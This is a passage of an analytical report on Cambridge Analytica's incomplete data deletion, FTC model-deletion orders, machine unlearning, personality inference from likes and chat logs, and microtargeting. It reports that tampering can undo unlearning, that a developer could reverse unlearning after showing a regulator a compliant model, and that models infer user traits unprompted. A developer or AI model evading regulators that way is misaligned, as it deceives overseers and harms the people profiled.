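The ICO's review of emails and interviews with former employees suggest that SCL's staff searched the servers by keyword in early 2016 and deleted the GSR data they found. In April 2017, around the time Nix signed, they ran scripts to delete more data from linked databases and backups, including a database called "kogan_import". SCL had therefore kept some of the data for more than a year after first telling Facebook that they were gone. A keyword search can easily miss a renamed file or a column of scores merged into a voter database.

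Besides the copies that went to Eunoia and the two universities, the ICO found data that appeared to come from GSR and SCL in private Gmail accounts and on various servers. It could not always tell whether the data came from Kogan's app. SCL's own employees were unsure how well the deletion had worked, so some of the false assurance may have come from ignorance rather than deceit. But the company also drew up plans to move its data offshore to avoid the ICO's scrutiny, and closed before it could carry them out.

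Unlike Facebook, the ICO could seize equipment, and it made sure that data and models in the seized material were destroyed where necessary. For copies elsewhere, it required the people and organisations it had contacted to certify deletion, and so relied on the same kind of document that had misled Facebook.

### The FTC's order of 2019

The FTC's *Final Order* against Cambridge Analytica, dated 25 November 2019 and announced in December, went further than Facebook's demand. It required the company to:

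- provide a sworn list, within ten days of the order taking effect, of everyone with whom it had shared the data or anything derived from them;
- delete the data within the same ten days, along with "any information or work product, including any algorithms or equations" that originated even partly from them; and
- confirm the deletion in a sworn statement within 30 days.

It also permanently banned the company from using or benefiting from the data. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) identifies this case as the origin of the model deletion order, also called algorithmic disgorgement. Under such an order, the researcher with the four survey-takers would have to destroy the numbers 50, 12 and -6 as well as the table.

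But by then Cambridge Analytica had been bankrupt for 18 months, and SCL Elections had been in liquidation since April. The bankruptcy trustee, who could legally act for Cambridge Analytica, commented on a draft of the order but did not object to it. Phillips explains that the FTC then removed some duties concerning company records that the draft had placed on the trustee, because it would otherwise have needed the bankruptcy court's permission. The duty to delete stayed in, but it is hard to see who could have sworn to an accurate list of recipients when SCL's staff had been confused about the deletion while the company was still operating.

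The order covers Cambridge Analytica's successors, its officers and employees, and anyone acting with them who knows of the order. It does not cover an independent recipient, such as a university or a former client that kept a list of scored voters. Separate settlements required Kogan and Nix to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from them, which closed the most obvious gap. But Phillips found that unnamed individuals or other entities still had the data or models based on them.

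### Later model deletion orders

The table lists the main settlements in which the FTC used the remedy again, and a 2026 case in which it did not.

| Year | Company | What the settlement required it to delete |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Everalbum, a photo storage app | Photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts, facial-recognition data from users who had not consented, and models developed from users' photos |
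| 2022 | WW, formerly Weight Watchers | Data collected from children without parental consent, and algorithms derived from them |
| 2023 | Ring, Amazon's home camera company | Data, models and algorithms derived from customer videos that it had unlawfully reviewed |
| 2023 | Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain | Facial-recognition images of customers, and models derived from them |
| 2024 | Avast, a security software company | Browsing data transferred to its subsidiary Jumpshot, and products or algorithms that Jumpshot derived from them |
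| 2026 | OkCupid, a dating site | Nothing |

The Everalbum order closely followed the wording of the 2019 order. Weil reports that it covered any model developed "in whole or in part" from the biometric data of the app's users. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, said it made the company forfeit "the fruits of its deception". The Rite Aid case differed because, according to Mintz (2024), it concerned an allegedly discriminatory use of AI. Deleting the models in that case also stopped the practice that had harmed people.

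The FTC has since become more reluctant to order deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes Commissioner Mark Meador, who said in March that people view deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", although all options remained open. JD Supra's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards* reports that the FTC had also been told to review its orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burden AI innovation. That instruction covers deletion orders, although the Rytr order, which the FTC cancelled, banned an AI service for writing reviews and did not concern deletion.

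The OkCupid case resembles Kogan's. In 2014 the dating site gave an outside company nearly three million user photos, along with location and other data, because OkCupid's founders had invested in it. The FTC alleged that OkCupid placed no contractual limits on how the company could use them. The settlement only bans OkCupid and its affiliate from misrepresenting how they handle data.

The recipient, Clarifai, had used the photos to train facial-recognition models. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, but some Democrats in Congress criticised the settlement as too weak. In April 2026 Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos, and told a congresswoman's office that it had deleted any models trained on them. It did not answer questions about how many models there were or how long they had been in use (Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after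 FTC scrutiny* (2026)). The public again has only the company's word for the deletions, and Clarifai may have benefited from the photos for more than a decade.

### Removing one person from a trained model

These orders deal with whole datasets. An AI developer may also have to remove a single user's conversations from a model, a process researchers call machine unlearning. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) quotes the ICO's view that erasing someone's data may require retraining or deleting the model.

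If Dev asks the researcher to erase his record, the researcher can remove its influence from the linear model by fitting the model again to the other three people. The formula then becomes 48 + 16p - 2r. One record makes a visible difference here because there are only four people. If there had been 1,000 people with the same likes and score as each of the four, erasing one person like Dev would have moved the weight for the poetry magazine only from 12 to about 12.001.

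Removal takes little computation here because the weights depend on a few totals, and the researcher can subtract Dev's contribution from each. A large language model has no such totals. Its developer adjusts billions of weights in many small steps, each starting from the result of the previous one, so a conversation used early in training affects all the later steps. Even the order of the training examples changes the final model, as *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) points out. Developers can respond to a deletion request in three ways.

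Full retraining means training a new model without the person's data. This completely removes the data's influence if the developer finds every copy, but doing it for each request would be extremely expensive for a large model. *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023) describes a cheaper design, in which the developer trains many small models on separate parts of the data and averages their results. To remove a person's data, the developer drops or retrains only the small model that was trained on it.

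The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. With 100 small models and 100 requests from people chosen at random, the expected share of models affected is:

1 - (1 - 1/100)^100 ≈ 63%

Deletion requests are not random. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* gives the example of security researchers who publish an attack that identifies particular people in the training data. Those people then have more reason than others to ask for deletion, so a deletion method that is reliable for random requests may fail.

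In **approximate unlearning**, the developer keeps the model and trains it a little further, for instance to make it worse at predicting the person's text while preserving its other abilities. The model should then behave as if it had never been trained on the text. But the developer usually cannot compare it with a model retrained without the text, because they chose this method to avoid the expense of retraining.

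With an **output filter**, the developer leaves the model unchanged and blocks answers about the person. *Algorithms that Remember* (2018) observed that Google appeared to handle search removals this way, filtering results without changing its trained search model. A filter works immediately and may be enough to stop a chatbot from repeating someone's address. However, the developer must keep a list of what to block, and anyone who has the model can run it without the filter.

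Recent experiments suggest that approximate unlearning often hides information without removing it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models that were supposed to have forgotten certain news articles and books. When the unlearning method was designed to preserve a model's other abilities, the models retained on average 21 percent of the knowledge they should have lost. That figure rose to 83 percent after the researchers compressed the models by storing each weight less precisely, a common way to save memory. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding often erased the change.

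Further training can also bring information back. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) undid leading unlearning methods within 16 training steps. To check whether such training simply teaches the model the facts again, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* The models recovered 88 percent of their pre-unlearning accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining.

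Leaving data out from the start works much better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material relevant to biological weapons from text before training models on it. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on that subject. These experiments mostly concern dangerous knowledge and published texts, so the figures may not apply to one person's emails.

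These attacks require access to the model's weights, which ordinary chatbot users don't have. But a developer that has misused data does have access, and could reverse the unlearning after showing a regulator that the model no longer answered certain questions. Approximate unlearning is therefore more useful for protecting people from other users than for taking away what the developer gained from the data.

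Even perfect unlearning would not prevent profiling. After the researcher erases Dev's record and refits the model, the new formula still estimates his openness at 62 from his two likes. *Algorithms that Remember* notes that removing one person usually has little effect on the patterns a model has learned, and that the right to be removed is more useful when people exercise it collectively. To stop the company from profiling him, Dev needs a ban on scoring him that applies whether or not his data helped train the model.

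### The European approach

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, considered models trained on unlawfully processed data in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. It rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of extracting personal data about people in the training set, either directly from the model or through questions to it. The Board distinguished three situations:

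- If the developer itself goes on using a model that contains personal data, regulators must decide case by case whether the unlawful training also makes the later use unlawful.
- If another company uses such a model, it should first carry out an appropriate check on whether the developer trained it lawfully.
- If the developer has made the model anonymous, the unlawful training should not affect the model's later operation. Data protection law still covers any new personal data that people enter into it.

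If a developer trains a model unlawfully, regulators can fine it, temporarily limit its processing, or order it to erase the data concerned. If erasing only part of the data is impossible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or, in wording that NALSAR Tech Law Forum quotes, "the AI model itself", provided the order is proportionate.

The European test depends on what a model contains, whereas the FTC's 2019 order covered models built from particular data. A personality model trained on thousands of app users, with one weight for each page, would probably reveal nothing about any individual user and so count as anonymous. A European company might then be able to keep using a model that the FTC's order would have required it to destroy. The company would still need a legal basis to score new people, and for this kind of model that protection matters more than the anonymity of the people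 in the training data.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that would sometimes accept output filtering as a substitute for deletion. A developer that found sensitive data, such as health information, in a training set or model despite having tried to keep it out would have to remove it. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer could leave the data in place but would have to prevent the model from using it in its answers or disclosing it to others.

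### When destroying the whole model is disproportionate

Cambridge Analytica had little ground to call model deletion excessive, because any model trained only on GSR's data was entirely a product of the misuse. The objection is much stronger for a large AI model. Suppose a developer wrongly trains a model on mailbox messages that make up one millionth of its training text. An order covering any model that originated "in whole or in part" from those messages would require destroying the entire model, including abilities unrelated to the messages.

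Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule. In ordinary disgorgement, courts require a causal link between the wrong and the gain, and limit the remedy to that gain. The FTC's wording includes neither safeguard and applies whether or not the company knew what it was doing. Wilf-Townsend also warns that private plaintiffs with small claims could use the threat of deletion to put a company's most valuable asset at risk. No court had ruled on the remedy when he wrote in 2025.

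*Position* (2026) makes the opposing argument that if a company only has to delete the source files after training a model, it keeps the main benefit of breaking the rules, and other companies learn that they can gain by doing the same. This is clearly right about deleting files alone. It is less convincing as a case for destroying every affected model, because a company keeps almost no benefit from data that added almost nothing to its model.

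A simple calculation shows how the two concerns interact. Let M be the value of a model trained with the wrongly obtained data, g the part of that value which the data contributed, and q the chance that a regulator finds out and orders deletion. A company that obeys the rules has a model worth M - g. A company that breaks them can expect (1 - q)M. Obeying is the better choice only if:

qM > g

With a 10 percent chance of discovery, the threat of having to delete a model deters a company from using data that would add 1 percent to the model's value. It does not deter a company whose model depends entirely on the data, because without breaking the rules that company would have no model to lose. Deletion by itself is therefore weakest as a deterrent in cases like Cambridge Analytica's, where it is easiest to justify. It deters most when the data adds little to the model, which is also when deletion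 is most disproportionate. Any profit made before discovery weakens the deterrent further.

Regulators would do better to combine a narrower deletion order with a financial penalty that accounts for the low chance that a violation will be discovered. US law often makes this difficult. In the OkCupid case, for example, the FTC had no authority to impose penalties for the violations it alleged, according to Reuters.

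Wilf-Townsend proposes that courts consider the company's culpability, the hardship on each side and the available alternatives. Suppose an AI developer secretly uses messages from connected mailboxes to train a separate personality predictor for its assistant. A court could order the developer to destroy the predictor without affecting people who use the assistant for other things. If the developer had instead mixed the messages into the training data of its main model, the court would have to choose between destroying far too much and relying on unlearning that the developer could reverse. Developers can avoid this problem by keeping such data out of the main model or using it only in removable components, but they have to decide this before training begins.

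## Inferring personality from data

Much of what SCL failed to delete consisted of personality scores, whose value depended on their accuracy. The fifth premise of the argument from precedent is that data such as page likes yield accurate profiles. SCL's leaders boasted about their methods in public, but Kogan later described the scores he had produced as poor.

### Disclosed, observed and inferred data

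The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate people, such as by predicting their health, economic situation, interests, reliability or behaviour. The definition does not mention accuracy, so a company that gives someone the wrong personality score has still profiled them.

A profile can contain three kinds of data:

- **Disclosed data** are what a person states, such as a survey answer or an age mentioned to a chatbot.
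- **Observed data** are what a service records about a person's behaviour, such as the pages they like or the hours at which they write.
- **Inferred data** are what someone computes from the other two, such as an estimate of how open a person is to new ideas.

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) distinguishes what a service records from what anyone can predict from the records. Facebook's permissions applied only to recorded data. A user could refuse an app access to their likes, but no permission covered predicted personality traits such as openness.

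Avoiding revealing pages did not protect users much either. Fewer than 5 percent of the users whom Kosinski and his co-authors labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page. Their model relied instead on popular pages that were each only slightly informative, such as those for Britney Spears and *Desperate Housewives*.

### The five traits

Psychologists often describe personality using five traits, known as the Big Five or, from their initials, as OCEAN. Each trait is a scale, and most people score somewhere near the middle. A questionnaire places people on the scale by asking how well certain statements describe them. The statements in the table come from a ten-item questionnaire used by Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*

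| Trait | A high scorer tends to be | Statement that raises the score | Statement that lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Curious and imaginative | "has an active imagination" | "has few artistic interests" |
| Conscientiousness | Organised and diligent | "does a thorough job" | "tends to be lazy" |
| Extraversion | Sociable and energetic | "is outgoing, sociable" | "is reserved" |
| Agreeableness | Trusting and cooperative | "is generally trusting" | "tends to find fault with others" |
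| Neuroticism | Easily worried or upset | "gets nervous easily" | "is relaxed, handles stress well" |

Some studies reverse the last scale and call it emotional stability.

### From page likes to scores

The 2013 study used data from 58,466 American volunteers who had taken tests through the myPersonality app and had liked 170 pages each on average. The method had four steps:

1. The researchers made a table with a row for each volunteer and a column for each of 55,814 pages, and entered a 1 wherever a volunteer had liked a page.
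2. They compressed the columns into 100 components. Each component is a weighted combination of pages that tend to attract the same people.
3. They fitted a formula that estimates a trait from the components, much like the earlier formula that estimated openness from liking a poetry magazine and a racing team.
4. They tested the formula on volunteers whose data they had left out when fitting it.

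GSR used the same general approach, with app users as the volunteers, and then applied the formula to their friends. In Phillips's example of how likes can combine, someone who liked hip-hop, George W. Bush and the romantic comedy *How to Lose a Guy in 10 Days* might be rated conventional and conservative.

Kosinski and his co-authors measured accuracy by correlation, which is 0 when two sets of scores have no linear relationship and 1 when they match perfectly. Scores predicted from likes correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion, and about 0.3 for the other three traits. The openness figure was close to the 0.50 correlation between the scores of people who took the questionnaire twice. The two figures were close partly because likes predicted openness well and partly because the questionnaire, with only 20 items for all five traits, measured it inconsistently.

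The model was much better at predicting party and gender. Given one Democrat and one Republican chosen at random, it could tell which was which 85 percent of the time. Given a man and a woman, it could do so 93 percent of the time. Choosing between two people is easier than classifying one, so these percentages overstate how well the model would do on a single voter. Even so, a campaign could learn more from likes about a voter's party than about their personality.

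The better-known result came two years later, in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), which used 86,220 volunteers and a 100-item questionnaire. Predictions from likes correlated with the volunteers' own answers at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for ratings by their Facebook friends. The longer questionnaire probably explains some of the improvement since 2013, because it measures each trait with less error. According to the University of Cambridge, the model needed ten likes to predict personality more accurately than a work colleague, 70 for a friend or housemate, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse.

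These figures measure how accurately the model and people who knew the volunteers predicted the volunteers' descriptions of themselves on a questionnaire. They are the source of the broader claim that Facebook data reveal a person better than their own family can. The model had learned from the answers of thousands of other people, an advantage that spouses did not have. Its judgements also predicted substance use, political attitudes and physical health better than friends' judgements did, although likes can reveal a person's politics without an estimate of their personality.

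Later research suggests that 0.56 is unusually high. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* summarises a meta-analysis of studies that predicted the five traits from social media data. The average correlations ranged from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion.

### What a correlation of 0.4 means for one person

*Toward Psychoinformatics* points out that a correlation of 0.4 means the two sets of scores share 16 percent of their variance (0.4 squared). It may be easier to think about how often the model puts a person in the correct half of the population, such as the more extraverted half.

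The correlation between predicted and measured scores can be drawn as an angle between two lines, where the cosine of the angle equals the correlation. The lines coincide if the scores match perfectly and meet at 90 degrees if they are unrelated. If both scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the chance that a person is above average on one and below average on the other is the angle divided by 180 degrees.

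For a correlation of 0.4 the angle is about 66.4 degrees, so the model chooses the wrong half 37 percent of the time and the correct half 63 percent of the time. In general, the chance of choosing the correct half with a correlation of r is:

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

| Correlation | Where it occurs | Correct half | Correct third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Guessing | 50% | 33% |
| 0.30 | Likes, the three weaker traits in 2013 | 60% | 42% |
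| 0.40 | Likes, extraversion in 2013 | 63% | 45% |
| 0.49 | Facebook friends in 2015 | 66% | 49% |
| 0.56 | Likes in 2015 | 69% | 52% |

By this measure, the model scored 69 percent in 2015 and Facebook friends scored 66 percent. A full profile is harder to get right than a single trait. If the model has a 63 percent chance of putting a person in the correct half on each trait, and its errors are unrelated, it gets all five right only 10 percent of the time.

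The same scores are more useful for selecting groups. Suppose a campaign picks the tenth of voters with the highest predicted neuroticism, using a model with a correlation of 0.4. About 77 percent of them would actually be above average in neuroticism. Most would not belong to the most neurotic tenth, but about 27 percent would, compared with 10 percent of a random selection.

### How accurate Kogan's scores were

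Kogan gave each score a confidence level based on how many pages the person had liked, and generally considered a score reliable only if the person had liked at least ten. That is a low standard. In the 2015 study, ten likes were enough to judge someone's personality more accurately than a work colleague could. In the 2013 research, accuracy kept rising with the number of likes, though each additional like contributed less. A friend who barely passed Kogan's threshold would therefore have had a much less reliable score than a typical volunteer in the Cambridge studies.

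GSR was also at a disadvantage because it fitted its formula to people who take surveys for money and applied it to their friends, who may have used Facebook differently. The Cambridge researchers had tested their formula on volunteers from the same pool as those they fitted it to, so their results may be better than GSR could expect.

After the scandal broke in 2018, Kogan told colleagues that GSR had probably been six times more likely to get everything about a person wrong than to get everything right. This sounds worse than useless, but it depends on what counts as right. Suppose he meant all five traits, the chance p of being right is the same for each, and the errors are unrelated. Then:

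((1 - p)/p)^5 = 6, so p is about 41 percent

If Kogan meant two halves of the population, 41 percent is worse than the 50 percent expected from guessing. If he meant low, middle and high thirds, it is better than the 33 percent expected from guessing, and corresponds to a correlation a little below 0.3. On that reading, his remark is consistent with the published research and puts the accuracy of GSR's scores near the lower end of the reported range. He also had a reason to understate their accuracy, since inaccurate scores made the project look less harmful.

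According to the ICO, SCL's staff downloaded free software libraries such as scikit, tried many standard model designs on each dataset and kept whichever predicted best. The ICO regarded this as ordinary practice and found no proprietary technology in it. The models had some success with people whose data SCL had used to build them, but the ICO thought their accuracy on anyone else was "likely much lower". A model can fit coincidences in the data used to build it, such as a page that happened to be popular among a few anxious participants, and these do not help predict other people's personalities.

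Internal messages showed that some of SCL's staff doubted the accuracy of the work and worried about how the company was presenting it. SCL advertised "over 5,000 data points per individual" on 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration. The ICO's judgement supports Kogan's, but the ICO did not publish a correlation for either GSR's scores or SCL's models.

SCL used its scores to find clusters of similar people who might receive the same advertisement. Weak scores work better for that than for describing an individual. The fifth premise is therefore true of groups but largely false of individuals, at least when the data are Facebook likes. This does not establish whether a moderately better list of people to target wins any votes.

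### Reading personality from conversations

GSR had to pay for a survey before it could score anyone. A large language model has already learned many associations between words and personality from its training text, so a developer can have it score someone's personality from their writing. Researchers call this a zero-shot test because the model gets no examples of people whose scores are known.

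Results so far vary widely. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), an early experiment, had GPT-4 chatbots estimate users' traits by talking with them instead of reading existing texts. The average correlation with questionnaire scores was 0.44 when the chatbot was instructed to draw out relevant information, but only 0.22 when it was told to keep the conversation natural. At those correlations, guesses about whether a user scores in the upper or lower half of the population on a trait would be right about 65 and 57 percent of the time, respectively.

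Unlike GSR, a chatbot can ask how someone spent the weekend and follow up on the answer. A formula based on likes can use only what the person happened to click. In this experiment, a single guided conversation gave the chatbot about as much information on personality as the 2013 model got from a user's page likes.

Zhu and his co-authors got much weaker results. They gave three models transcripts of interviews with American adults about recent emotional and social experiences, using 518 of the 555 interviews they had collected. They then compared the models' personality scores with the participants' scores on a questionnaire taken in the same session. No correlation reached 0.30, and most were below 0.15. GPT-4.1 Mini did best, with a correlation of 0.25 for conscientiousness.

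The models were nevertheless very consistent. In repeated runs, one model's conscientiousness scores agreed perfectly, but they agreed poorly with participants' self-reports. A company that tested its profiling system only for consistency could easily mistake that consistency for accuracy. The amount of text also mattered. Excerpts of about 100 words gave correlations close to zero for most traits, while about 1,000 words worked better than either the short excerpts or the full interview.

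A more recent study, *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026), reached a different conclusion using spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. First author Aidan Wright and his colleagues found that models including ChatGPT, Claude and LLaMa could predict participants' personality, behaviour and daily emotions as well as or better than the people closest to them, according to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*.

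The two studies may disagree because they used different kinds of text and different personality measures. A diary or a stream of thought lets people choose what to talk about, while Zhu's interviewers followed a script about particular experiences. Zhu's questionnaire also had only two items per trait, which makes the scores noisy and limits how well any model can match them. Zhu's models were smaller than the best available, so better models might achieve higher correlations.

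Survey data still help developers infer personality. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that models' scores agreed more with people's self-reports when researchers customised the models more closely to the task, and that zero-shot models did worst. A developer with personality questionnaires from some of its users could therefore use them to improve its scores for the rest, much as GSR did.

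The most relevant evidence comes from real chat histories. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users. They trained RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model, to sort users into three classes on each trait. It beat chance in several cases but not all. The clearest example was extraversion in chats about relationships and personal reflection, with accuracy 44 percent higher than the baseline. If the three classes were equally common, that would be a rise from 33 to about 48 percent, roughly as good as the Facebook friends in 2015.

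Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports that the highest accuracy in the study was 61 percent. This is not comparable with the 63 percent in the worked example, because the study used three classes and the example used two. The model predicted agreeableness and emotional stability well and conscientiousness poorly, and it was more accurate with longer chat histories. The researchers thought the risk to any one person was small but saw "major risks at large scale", such as political propaganda.

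### Errors that follow stereotypes

Demographic traits are easier to infer than personality, even when users don't state them. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then used Llama 3.3, a freely available model, to infer each person's country, gender and age group from the remaining messages.

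The model's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false ones and equals 1 for a perfect result, was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. The first 5 percent of a user's history already contained most of the information about country and gender.

The mistakes were systematic. The model tended to associate technical topics with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans and contemporary interests with young people. It classified half of the women as men and about half of the Pakistani users as people from elsewhere, often Americans or Britons. It did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. A method can therefore perform well on average and still fail almost entirely for some groups, and none of the correlations for personality rule out a similar pattern.

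Language models may also invent details about users. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested 12 models from seven families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. It attributes over-inference, in which a model adds details about a user that their messages do not support, to language models in general and not to one company's training. It also warns against relying on a model's own check of its profile. Being profiled wrongly is a different harm from having private information exposed, and narrower access to data could make it worse if the model fills the gaps with assumptions.

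### What ChatGPT stored about its users

These experiments show what a model can infer when researchers ask it to. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT's memory had kept during ordinary use. Its 80 participants came from a group of 300 users who had obtained their data under the GDPR right of access and donated it. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes the full collection of 825,000 interactions. ChatGPT's records mark each change to its memory, so the researchers could trace every entry to the message that triggered it. They found 2,050 entries, from 65 of the 80 participants.

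| Finding | Share of entries | How the researchers labelled it | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created without a detected request | 96% | Keyword search for words such as "remember" or "save" | Not given |
| Contains personal data | 28% | GPT-4o, using the GDPR's definitions | 74%, on a sample of 100 |
| Contains psychological information | 52% | GPT-4o, using seven kinds of mental state | 93% |
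| Directly stated or paraphrased from the user's words | 77% | GPT-4o, on a five-point scale | 94%, on a sample of 50 |

The first figure is probably a little too high. A keyword search misses requests in unexpected wording, and the keywords listed in the study are all English, although 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. But the search would have to have missed a great many requests to change the conclusion that ChatGPT, rather than the user, usually decides what to store. OpenAI states in its documentation that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked.

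The figure for personal data is almost certainly too low under the GDPR, which counts any information about an identifiable person as personal data. A memory entry belongs to someone's account, so even "User likes Nirvana" qualifies. GPT-4o evidently applied the definition more narrowly, and two human annotators agreed with each other on only 88 percent of the sample.

Seven percent of the memory entries contained data in the GDPR's special categories, such as health and religion, which get stronger protection. Over half of the participants with memories had at least one such entry, and 35 percent had one about their health. OpenAI's documentation says it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless asked, so either this training often fails or users asked for some of these entries.

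The psychological information was mostly about what people wanted, and very little of it resembled an OCEAN score. Desires appeared in 73 percent of the psychological entries, intentions in 16 percent and emotions in 14 percent. One entry recorded a fear of failure in career decisions. A persuader might find that more useful than a neuroticism score, because it includes what the person worries about as well as suggesting that they worry.

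ChatGPT's memory consisted mainly of data that users had disclosed, but some entries were inferred. After one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT stored that the user liked Nirvana, a small and plausible inference. On the researchers' scale, 14 percent of entries were logical inferences, 5 percent had weak support and 4 percent had none, though some of the unsupported entries may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see.

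The participants came from a paid research panel, lived mostly in the United States and Europe, and were nearly three-quarters male. Each had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and held at least 100 conversations. Less frequent users would probably have fewer memory entries. The study covers only one company's memory feature, which may have changed since.

### Limiting data without limiting inference

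A Facebook permission could stop GSR from getting the likes it needed to score users. Limits on an AI assistant's access to a mailbox or calendar work less well, because users supply revealing text themselves when they ask for help. The assistant can use a message about a quarrel with a sister both to give advice and to estimate the user's agreeableness. The experiment with GPT-4 showed that one ordinary conversation gives only a rough estimate, but a guided conversation gives a better one, and access rules don't prevent the assistant from asking questions.

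Switching off memory would not prevent this either, because anyone who has the conversations can produce memory entries from them. Dash and colleagues used open models to imitate ChatGPT's memory feature, either giving them ten examples or fine-tuning them on about 87. Human raters judged around 80 percent of the results very similar to the real entries. When the researchers applied the models to all the users' messages, the share of entries with psychological information rose from 52 percent to between 55 and 59 percent.

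Dash and colleagues also built a tool that rewrites messages before the user sends them, turning "I really need to quit smoking cannabis", for example, into a general question about strategies for quitting. The rewrite removes the disclosure, and in a small test the answers remained about as useful. But an assistant can still guess why someone is asking, particularly if the same account asks about withdrawal symptoms the next day. Zaman and Garimella's results suggest that removing explicit statements leaves many clues.

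Rules limiting outsiders' access to data still matter a great deal, because a campaign has little use for a profile without a name. GSR could match its scores to voters because it had their names, birth dates and locations. A company with an anonymous chat log would have to infer those details, and a model that often gets a user's age group wrong cannot infer a birth date.

The number of people a company can profile also depends on its access to data. A language model can score a stranger's personality without a survey, but it still needs something the stranger wrote. To profile 30 million people from conversations, an outside company would have to obtain conversations from all of them. A partner app that receives only a hotel booking could infer little about a person. GSR reached 30 million people because Facebook supplied the likes of people who had never used GSR's app.

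The AI developer faces neither obstacle, since it has all its users' conversations and usually an email address for each account.

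## Whether profiles make persuasion stronger

Personality scores that often misjudge individuals can still help a campaign choose advertisements for groups. The sixth premise of the argument from precedent is that profiles make persuasion stronger. It combines three claims that need separate evidence:

1. A message changes some people's minds.
2. A message matched to a person's profile changes more minds than the best single message sent to everyone.
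3. Personality improves the matching beyond what age, party or other plain facts already allow.

A campaign can show everyone the same effective advertisement without using personal data, so evidence that political messages work doesn't show that profiling makes them more persuasive. An argument for limiting profiles requires evidence that matching messages to people's profiles increases persuasion, and an argument against psychographic profiles in particular requires evidence that personality data adds to that effect.

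### Cambridge Analytica's influence on elections

In December 2016 the Swiss magazine *Das Magazin* claimed that Cambridge Analytica's personality profiles had decisively changed the presidential election in Donald Trump's favour, as Krotzek recounts in *Inside the Voter's Mind* (2019).

The ICO found that, despite the publicity, SCL used ordinary methods and its staff were sceptical. Some of SCL's scores were based mainly on likes for pages such as "Obama the worst president in US history" and "National Rifle Association". Liking such a page largely reveals a person's politics, and a campaign learns little more by estimating how neurotic that person is. AggregateIQ, which placed SCL's online advertisements, sometimes targeted voters by how persuadable they seemed. This saves money by helping a campaign decide whom to contact, but it doesn't make the message more persuasive.

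The ICO also found signs that SCL had used similar models, including predicted personality traits, with data from the Republican National Committee. The evidence suggests that such models were not used in the British referendum. Cambridge Analytica did limited work for the campaign group Leave.EU, analysing membership data from the UK Independence Party. SCL and GSR had apparently planned to profile British voters in 2014 but never did. AggregateIQ worked for Vote Leave, the main campaign to leave the EU, using personal data that Vote Leave supplied and a standard Facebook tool that finds users similar to those on a list.

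Some doubts about the record remain. In January 2021 a member of the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee told Elizabeth Denham, then head of the ICO, that newly published documents suggested closer ties between AggregateIQ and Cambridge Analytica than she had described. Denham replied that her office had found no close relationship at the time of the referendum. The US Senate Intelligence Committee had reported that it could not obtain Cambridge Analytica's corporate communications because British authorities had seized them. Denham said the Senate committee never asked her office for them.

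Fuller records would not show how much effect the advertising had, because nobody compared the people who saw it with similar people who saw something else. Researchers sometimes overstate what is known. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) state as fact that the company used data from 50 million voters to target advertisements in the 2016 presidential election. The ICO suspected some use of the data but could not establish it. The premise that profiles make persuasion stronger therefore has to rest on experiments by other people.

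### When matching can help

Matching messages to profiles helps only if different people respond best to different messages. Suppose a campaign has two messages, and half the voters are anxious and the other half are calm. The invented figures below show added support in points on a 100-point scale.

| Message | Anxious voters | Calm voters | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Jobs | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
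| The better one for each group | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Matching adds 1.5 points here. If the crime message had moved both groups by 4 points, matching would have added nothing. Hackenburg and Margetts cite research suggesting that political messages usually move different groups in broadly similar ways.

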